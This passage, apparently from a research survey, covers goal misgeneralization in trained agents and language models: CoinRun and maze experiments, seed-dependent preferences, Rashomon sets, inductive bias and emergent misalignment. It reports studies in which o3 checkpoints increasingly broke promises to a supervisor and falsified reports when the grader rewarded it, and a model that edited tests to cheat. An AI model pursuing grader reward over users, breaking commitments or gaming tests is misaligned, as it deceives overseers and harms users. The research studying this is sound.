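Raising the share of distinguishing mazes also helps only against the proxy goal that those mazes distinguish from the intended one. Suppose the designers move the cheese to the bottom-right corner in a fifth of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the top-left corner will now miss the cheese in those mazes. But a mouse could learn to go to whichever of the two corners has the cheese, and to the top-left corner if neither does. No training maze distinguishes this new proxy goal from the intended one, so the mouse would lose nothing in training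 and still ignore cheese in the middle of the maze.

### Possible, but how likely?

The lemma and the theorem prove that the corner-seeking mouse is among the agents that fit the training, along with the cheese-seeking mouse, but they don't give a probability of goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit equally well. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their framework cannot predict whether training will produce the intended goal or the misgeneralized one.

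Counting also would not predict which goal training produces, even after grouping equivalent objectives, because a training algorithm does not sample from P(ε) or G(ε) at random. Even if corner-seeking policies outnumbered cheese-seeking ones by a million to one, an algorithm that learns to recognize objects more easily than positions could still return a cheese-seeking policy every time.

Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for an agent to learn an unintended goal. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended reward in training but much less so afterwards. They expect most real tasks to meet both conditions, but an agent may still learn the intended goal when they are met. In their view, the outcome then depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. *Understanding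 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem in a small controlled setting and tries to predict from an agent's training history which goal it will pursue off-distribution.

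## Experiments on the goals of trained agents

The corner-seeking mouse fits its training, but its designers can't tell from this how often training produces such a mouse. To find out, researchers train agents on tasks that fit more than one goal, then change the environment so that the goals conflict. Some also repeat the training with new random seeds to see whether it produces the same goal each time.

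### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the first such experiments with deep reinforcement learning. They adapted four games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels. Their agents were neural networks that received only the screen's pixels as input.

| Game | Rewarded for | Training levels | Test levels | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
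| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the upper-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper-right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | Line in a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

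The CoinRun agents still dodged enemies and obstacles on the way to the wrong place, so they had kept their skills. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each game was consistent across several random seeds, but don't give separate results for each seed.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often an agent running to the end would have touched an invisible coin. Agents missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, even when the coin had been at the end of every training level. The coin therefore influenced them somewhat, though usually not enough to change where they went.

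Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. But in the cheese maze, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers randomized the cheese's position within quite a large region around that corner.

In keys and chests, unlike the other games, the agent must collect keys to get the reward, so collecting them is a mistake only when the agent can't use them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used a version of this game to check that low scores came from the wrong goal rather than a loss of skill. In their test levels an agent could reach at most three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably giving too much weight to collecting them. The number of keys carried suggested that low-scoring agents were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy goal of collecting keys.

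Even after a test rules out the intended goal, several other goals may fit the agent's behavior. The CoinRun agents might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two goals by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through.

The agent's policy and critic learned different proxies from the same training. The critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to its estimates.

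The researchers inferred all these goals by watching the agents. They tested their formal definition, which compares agent and device explanations, only on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The definition gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the old goal came from an agent, and about 7% that a mostly random path did. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

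### A hundred agents that differ only in their seed

In the maze with a line, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) identifies a flaw in the test that makes this result weaker evidence that the agent prefers colour to shape. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time, so in many trials the agent could not have seen the red line.

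They built a simpler maze without this problem. It was always five squares by five, the objects had pure colours, and there were no dead ends, so neither object could block the way to the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. Only the random seed differed between runs, and the seed affected both the network's starting weights and its training mazes. The researchers then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing a yellow gem and a line of a different colour, and recorded which object it reached first.

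The researchers counted steps to check the agents' competence. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps on average, while one moving at random took about 96. An agent that usually reached the gem first but needed 90 steps would not count as competently pursuing it. The researchers also measured accidental contact by testing an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time because it was on the way to the line, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of the mazes as a full preference for it.

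With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents were competent and strongly preferred the gem, though several competent agents had no preference. With a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line while others preferred the gem, so the same training procedure had produced competent agents that made opposite choices. When the line was blue, some agents became much less competent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how computers store colour. An image is three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. Nothing in training favours either grid, except perhaps the background colours.

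Suppose the background is black, and an agent that can see both objects prefers the line because that was the shape in training. The explanation then predicts these choices:

| Test | Agent using the red grid | Agent using the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both, picks the line | Sees only the gem, picks the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem, picks the gem | Sees both, picks the line |
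| Red line or green line | Picks the red line | Picks the green line |

The same agent can therefore seem to care about shape in one test and colour in another.

To check the explanation, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the table predicts. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56), so something else must also have mattered. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which the table does not predict.

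Another result contradicts the simple explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid contains information about the line. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the gem. The researchers had expected the agents to agree. An agent using only the red grid should have chosen the yellow line, because it looks exactly like a red one in that grid. The researchers could not explain why so many chose the gem.

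The experiment shows that the seed can determine which unintended goal an agent pursues. It is weaker evidence about how agents treat colour and shape in general, because photographs rarely contain pure colours and an agent may not learn much about either in a tiny maze. The researchers expect agents trained on more complex images to have real preferences between colour and shape.

### Rare agents

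Ramanauskas and Şimşek had noticed some unusual agents, so they trained 512 more, this time to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, which gives an agent more ways to find the line. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair.

Only one of the 512 agents was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another performed worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour, such as red and blue. Two did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue grid. One was highly competent in every test and had no colour preference.

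A developer who trains only a few agents would probably never see behaviour this rare. If one run in 512 produces it, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 2% in ten runs and about 18% in 100.

Among 512 agents, some oddities will be due to chance. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, which the researchers consider almost certainly a statistical accident. Chance in the tests is less likely to explain the strongest outliers, because testing an agent on 1,000 mazes measures its preference to within a few percentage points. But a single example gives only a rough idea of how common such an agent is.

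### Preferences that training did not require

Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated one kind of training many times. Brown and Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead varied the training and asked whether each agent's choices between unfamiliar objects followed a pattern.

The agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object of a fixed colour and shape. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) gave 12 possible goals. One agent was trained for each goal, and copies of each agent were then retrained on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

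These agents never had to choose between objects during training, because each maze contained only one. For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent through 100 mazes for each pair and counted how often it reached each object first.

They then gave every object a score for each agent and checked whether the scores predicted its choices. If object A has score a and object B has score b, the predicted probability of choosing A is

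P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If an agent chooses a red cross over a red ring 73% of the time, and a red ring over a blue ring 73% of the time, each gap in score is about 1. The gap between the red cross and the blue ring is then about 2, so the agent should choose the cross over the blue ring 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose the red cross over the red ring, the red ring over the blue ring, and the blue ring over the red cross.

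The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of these held-out comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This excludes near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The 89.7% is an average over nearly 300 agents, including another 190 that had trained on other combinations of goals, often with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

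An agent trained only to reach a red cross would have earned the same reward whether it preferred blue rings to green diamonds or the reverse. Yet each agent had a fairly consistent ranking, which depended largely on how much an object resembled the agent's earlier goals. In that limited sense, the agents behaved as if they had goals that the reward had never specified.

Most objects in the ranking scored below the option of reaching nothing before time ran out, so agents typically did not pursue them. A network could make consistent choices without representing a goal, for example by responding to each colour and shape with a fixed strength.

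Shape usually affected the choices more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem seemed to show. But this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the weakest effect of all, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

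Preferences learned from earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although it was not rewarded for either feature in the second stage. When both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could therefore change the final preferences.

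The main weakness of the design is that each agent was trained with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that the seed alone can reverse a preference, so a single agent's ranking may be partly due to luck. Patterns that recur across many combinations of goals are more trustworthy. All the agents also had the same training algorithm and the same kinds of network and maze.

### Identical behaviour that comes apart

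In all of these experiments, the agents might already have behaved slightly differently in training. Gross and colleagues ruled this out with their stricter definition of a Rashomon set, which requires policies to behave identically in the training environment but rely on their inputs differently.

The researchers simulated a taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A program computed an optimal policy, and 100 neural networks, each starting from a different random seed, learned to copy that policy's action in every state. The researchers then worked out every state that each network's policy could reach and the exact probability of every move between states. They did this instead of comparing the networks on sample journeys because random events could make identical policies look different or hide a rare disagreement.

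Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. The researchers then ranked each policy's inputs by how strongly a small change in each would affect its output. Some policies, for example, were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's horizontal position, while for others the reverse was true.

Next, they took five of these policies with different rankings and raised the number of jobs. The table gives the probability of completing all of them:

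| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Policies that no test with five jobs could have distinguished behaved differently when given a sixth. A majority vote did better than a randomly chosen policy at six and seven jobs, but it always failed at eight, where policy 2 sometimes succeeded. All ten jobs could still be finished using only actions that at least one of the five policies recommended at each step, but something else had to choose the right action each time.

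It is unclear whether these failures are goal misgeneralization, because the researchers measured only whether the taxi finished its jobs. The failing policies may have been pursuing another goal, or they may have stopped working. The networks also learned by copying an expert instead of from reward.

The results don't show that the different input rankings caused the policies to diverge, either. That would require a comparison with policies that share a ranking, which might diverge just as much. The rankings are also a crude guide to how a policy works. In every policy the researchers list, the most important input is a marker for whether the task is over, which presumably doesn't change while the taxi is driving.

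### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

There is much less evidence of this kind for language models. When Fehlauer and colleagues compared models with different seeds, they measured next-token predictions, which do not reveal a goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) comes closer with an experiment similar to CoinRun. The right answer to every multiple-choice question in training was option A. The reward was accurate, but the model learned to pursue the answer's position.

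Developers can separate those two goals by shuffling the options. Separating the goal of serving users from the goal of getting high scores from the grader, the automated process that rates a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, is harder because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by teaching models that the grader rewards something other than what users want.

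The researchers fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described what each party preferred. They did not put this information in the prompt because a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test and act accordingly. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on those preferences, so the models had no such behaviour to copy.

Most of the invented preferences concerned harmless programming style. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with a loop or with a more compact expression called a list comprehension. A model that uses more comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them might be trying to please the grader, or it might have concluded that users like them too. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law favoured comprehensions, it decided that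 the leadership must agree with the law and started using them.

The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (share when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops)

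If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model's choices favour users.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader, but the method might also have been at fault.

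They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved copies) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against users, the leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

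| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who tested the late checkpoint only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model had a reason to falsify reports to regulators.

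The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the models did not always recall those beliefs while working. A small gap could therefore mean that the grader has little influence on a model or that the documents had little effect. The method also compares only the parties the researchers chose, so something they left out, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, might have had more influence than the grader.

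The four checkpoints are stages of one run, so they don't show whether another seed would have produced the same trend. It is also unclear whether the two goals earned equal reward during training. If a grader sometimes accepts a solution that cheats, a model that aims to please the grader earns more reward than one that serves users. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests meant to check its code. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. If o3's training included similar flaws, the reward may have favoured pleasing the grader, and the trend would be partly due to a misspecified reward.

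## Which of the good models training returns

A Rashomon set contains every model that fits the training about equally well, but training may return some of them in almost every run and others almost never. The difference comes from inductive bias, which can lie in the network's architecture, the order of the data or the learning algorithm. To predict whether a mouse will run to the corner, its designers need to know which policies are good and how likely training is to return each one.

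### A probability for each good model

Let p(f) be the probability that a training run returns model f, taking into account the random starting weights and the random order of the data. If every run ends in the Rashomon set, these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a behaviour B is then

P(B) = Σ p(f), summed over the good models f that show behaviour B

Here are two invented Rashomon sets for the mouse. In the large one, training returns each corner-seeking policy with probability one in a billion.

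| Rashomon set | Corner-seeking policies | Cheese-seeking policies | Runs that return a corner-seeker | Chance that two runs differ in goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Small | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

In the large set, 99.9% of the policies seek the corner, but 99.9% of training runs return one that seeks the cheese. The small set has only two policies, but the designers cannot predict which one they will get.

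Researchers can estimate P(B) by repeating training with new seeds, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did. If a behaviour never appears in n runs, they can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n, or 3% for 100 runs. Most developers can't afford to train a large language model even ten times, so they would need a theory of inductive bias instead.

### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, training tends to find functions that occupy more of parameter space. Small differences in shape can produce huge differences in volume. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains, if one minimum is twice as flat as another along each of N parameters, its region is 2^N times as large. A region only 1% wider along each of 1,000 parameters has about 21,000 times the volume.

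Mingard and colleagues proposed a closely related idea, that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler. SGD is the standard way to train a network, by repeatedly changing the weights a little to reduce the loss on a few examples. Let P₀(f) be the probability that randomly drawn starting weights already compute the function f. If SGD were an exact Bayesian sampler, it would return each function that fits the data with probability

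p(f) = P₀(f) / Σ P₀(g), summed over all functions g that fit the data

Suppose two functions fit the training data perfectly, but one in 10¹⁰ random draws of the weights computes the first and only one in 10¹² computes the second. Training would then return the first about 99% of the time, although both have the same loss.

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis without gradient descent. One of their methods, "Guess & Check", draws random weights until it finds a network whose training loss is below a threshold. Among such networks, the chance of returning a given kind depends only on the volume that kind occupies. Scherlis and Belrose recount that these methods generalized much like gradient descent on very simple tasks. Gradient descent therefore wasn't necessary for good generalization on those tasks.

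Guessing becomes impractical as the number of training cases grows. If each random network has a 50% chance of getting each training case right, fitting 20 cases takes about a million guesses on average, and fitting 50 takes about 10¹⁵. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by estimating the volume of the region around a trained network.

Such an estimate covers one region, while P(B) depends on all the regions with the same behaviour. If cheese-seeking networks fill one region of volume 1,000 and corner-seeking networks fill a million separate regions of volume 1 each, the volume hypothesis predicts a corner-seeking mouse 99.9% of the time. An analyst who measured the region around only one network of each kind would predict a cheese-seeking mouse instead. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* similarly notes that very flat minima may exist that training never finds, because many smaller ones can together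 occupy more space.

The paper also reports some evidence for the hypothesis. "Poisoned" minima, which generalize extremely badly, had much smaller volumes than the minima that ordinary training finds.

### A bias from the optimizer

Later experiments gave conflicting results about whether volume is enough. In one set, researchers drew random weights until a network made no training errors, and the resulting networks generalized badly. In another, estimates using molecular dynamics, a method from physics, supported the volume hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the two sets used different amounts of training data, and they studied the range in between.

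Researchers studied binary networks, whose weights can take only two values. They used a sampling algorithm from physics to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. These counts show how well a random network with perfect training accuracy would do on the test. Gradient learning did better than random sampling across several architectures and data sets, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

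The optimizer therefore adds its own bias, at least when data are scarce and possibly when they are plentiful. Two methods can have the same average test accuracy but return different mixtures of goals, just as cheese-seeking and corner-seeking mice score the same in mazes with the cheese in the corner.

Training in stages gives another reason to doubt that volume alone determines which policy training returns. In Brown and Young's mazes, preferences from an agent's first goal persisted after it had trained on a second. If training returned policies only according to their volume among those that fit the latest task, earlier tasks would make no difference.

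### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young try to predict these preferences with a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes w.

The objects in the mazes have four possible colours and six possible shapes. A list φ of ten entries describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The object's value to the agent is

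v = φ·Sw

The saliency matrix S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. If the maze contains only this object, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is e^v/(1 + e^v).

To simulate a training stage, the researchers adjust w in small steps to increase

J = P + τh(P)

where P is the predicted probability of reaching that stage's goal. The entropy h(P) is highest when P is 50%, so the second term stops the goal's value from growing forever. Setting the slope of J to zero gives v = 1/τ. With τ = 0.25, for example, the goal's value rises to 4 and the agent reaches it 98% of the time. The values of w at the end of one stage are the starting point for the next.

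Every step changes w in the same direction, Sᵀφ. If a stage runs until J stops rising, the result is

w_new = w_old + (1/τ − v_old) Sᵀφ / |Sᵀφ|²

In a simplified case, every feature is equally salient, no feature affects another, all ten numbers start at zero and τ = 0.25. Each stage must raise its goal's value to 4, and colour and shape each provide half of the increase needed.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
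|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, red is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, so the red cross needs only 2 more. Red and cross gain 1 each, so cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The second stage doesn't lower the value of diamonds, so when this agent reaches either a blue diamond or a blue cross, it reaches the diamond first 73% of the time, even though its latest goal was a cross. Reversing the stages reverses this preference. Brown and Young's real agents showed the same effects.

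Unequal saliency changes the split. If the entry for crosses in S is 2 and the others are still 1, training on a red cross gives cross a value of 3.2 and red a value of 0.8. An agent with these values would prefer a blue cross to a red diamond.

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value of w, 57 numbers in all, to the choices of 298 agents, rather than deriving S from the network's architecture. A model with this many adjustable numbers could fit past agents well and still fail on new ones, so they ran three harder tests. They held out a quarter of the training histories, predicted two-stage agents after fitting only one-stage agents, and predicted agents that had trained alongside an unrewarded object after fitting only agents that had not.

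The model had the lowest prediction error in every test among the methods they compared. Predictions were worse if they ignored the first training stage. A version that combined both stages but ignored their order did nearly as well as the full model, so order probably accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents. (The 89.7% accuracy in their earlier test came from scores fitted to each agent's own choices, not from this method.)

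The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits mazes built from colours and shapes but may not suit more complicated goals. It also gives only one prediction for each training history, so a prediction that agents will choose two objects equally often could mean that every agent is indifferent, or that half the seeds produce agents that prefer one object and half produce agents that prefer the other.

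### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in 2025. Researchers have since produced it with other data, such as risky financial advice. The financial examples fit both a narrow rule (give bad advice about money) and a broad one (give bad advice about everything), so the two rules can have the same training loss.

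Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to make training return the narrow rule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each point. A different schedule might lead the model to a different minimum. None of the schedules (29, according to the conference abstract) produced a model with both an equal or lower training loss and better alignment on broad questions.

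Some pairs of runs seemed at first to be exceptions, with one run slightly better on both measures. These differences shrank as the researchers collected more answers, as sampling error would. In most of their other experiments, which used several models and data sets, misalignment rose as the training loss fell.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all cause broad misalignment. A narrow solution may still exist. They cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. Even if each schedule counts as an independent draw, 29 runs would have about a 5% chance of missing a narrow solution that training returns in one run out of ten. The test also covered only one model and one kind of advice.

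The model's state before fine-tuning also affected which questions it would later answer harmfully. Zhang and colleagues recorded its internal activity as it processed each test question, before any training on harmful data. They used these recordings to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also produced emergent misalignment, but found that the results depended heavily on superficial properties of the data. They fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and used another language model to judge the answers.

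At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to undo most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the model could have learned a difference in length as well as safety. When the researchers made the answers similar in length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

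The length control weakens the claim that misalignment is quick to reverse more than it weakens the claim that misalignment occurs. It is also compatible with the results from the 29 schedules, because Zhang and colleagues used the same data for every schedule, while Rao and colleagues changed the data. Together, the studies suggest that a developer who wants a different solution should change the training examples before changing the learning schedule.

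### Varied training and reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can make a habit more common even if the reward does not depend on it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The trait's average level was E[s] and is now E[ωs]. The probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, so E[ω] = 1, and the change is

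E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and a training step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely. The covariance between the presence of this reasoning and the relative change in an answer's probability is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the share rises to 30%. This happens whether the reasoning caused the reward or just tended to occur alongside whatever did.

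Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a user's hint, and the share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The equation closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong hints. But the equation holds for any change in the probabilities, and the researchers calculated ω by comparing the model before and after each step, so the match confirms that they measured the change accurately. It doesn't explain why certain answers gained probability, and the equation could not have predicted the change before training.

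Predicting which model training will return requires assumptions about what makes a trait useful. *Physics of RL*, a post on an AI alignment forum, uses a toy model in which each answer relies either on reasoning about how to get reward or on a task-specific skill. Training shifts the model towards whichever approach gets more reward, and each approach improves with use. Some of this learning transfers to similar tasks.

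With one kind of task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it gets more reward from the start or improves much faster. More varied training can help it further. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps. With one kind of task, a task-specific skill can get all 1,000 steps of practice. With 100 equally common kinds, each such skill gets about ten, while a strategy that works on every task can still benefit from all 1,000. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more kinds of task it needs to become dominant.

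This conclusion assumes that reasoning about reward works better on average than the task-specific skills and transfers between tasks at least as well. The toy model also leaves out any difficulty in learning to reason about reward. One commenter notes that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably transfers well too. Varied training should therefore also favour general skills that developers want.

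Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They hope such measurements will let people compare and test arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

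The evidence on reward-seeking in real training runs is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The toy model suggests that more varied training favours reward-seeking, but comparing o3 with Olmo 3 cannot test this because the two may differ in many other ways. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computation, some on a few kinds of task and others on many.

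## Is goal misgeneralization the same phenomenon?

Goal misgeneralization is close to a special case of underspecification. It is a poorer match for predictive multiplicity as researchers usually measure it, and some cases may not come from a tie between equally good policies.

### The case for a single phenomenon

A lending rule belongs to the Rashomon set if its loss is within ε of the best, and likewise a policy belongs to P(ε) if its return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define their set of approximately optimal policies this way, though they don't call it a Rashomon set. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines a similar set for goals, with a tolerance of zero. This "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action was the best one in every state it visited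 during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

Researchers who study goal misgeneralization also explain it in these terms. Shah and colleagues attribute it to underspecified feedback. They describe two settings of a network's parameters that both do well on the training data but behave differently on test data. Inductive bias and chance determine which one the designers get. This part of the explanation applies equally to a lending model. Langosco and colleagues also describe CoinRun and their mazes as underspecified, citing D'Amour and colleagues, who consider their own work closely related to research on Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity. D'Amour and colleagues connect such failures to a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference meaning that some combination of features never occurs in the data.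 CoinRun fits this description because the agents never saw a coin in the middle of a level during training.

The failure doesn't require reinforcement learning, either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, so the computer always asked the user for two values before it answered. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the user entered 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" The samples fitted two goals: asking for whatever is unknown, and asking at least one question before answering. (The prompt also told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values, so the instructions separated the two goals even though the samples did not.)

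### Agreement in training and conflict elsewhere

Researchers usually measure ambiguity and discrepancy on cases from the training distribution, where low error limits how often two classifiers can disagree. If neither makes any errors, they never disagree. A cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse can both be perfect in training if the cheese is always in the corner, then go to different places in every new maze. Measuring predictive multiplicity only in training would not reveal this difference.

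The limit on disagreement also does not hold for actions in training, because two mice can take different routes of equal length and both be right. Counting conflicting actions would therefore exaggerate how much good policies differ. Comparing where the mice end up, or how much return they collect, is more useful.

These differences are in how people measure disagreement. The definition of a Rashomon set does not specify which cases to compare its members on. The lender's two rules could agree about every past applicant but conflict at the new branch. Underspecification covers this kind of hidden conflict, and moving the cheese to a new place in the maze is a stress test for it.

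Agents may do more damage when the conflict appears. In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that used a wrong order. The agent kept following, although it could observe its penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Shah and colleagues use such cases to argue that coherent failures can be more harmful than random ones.

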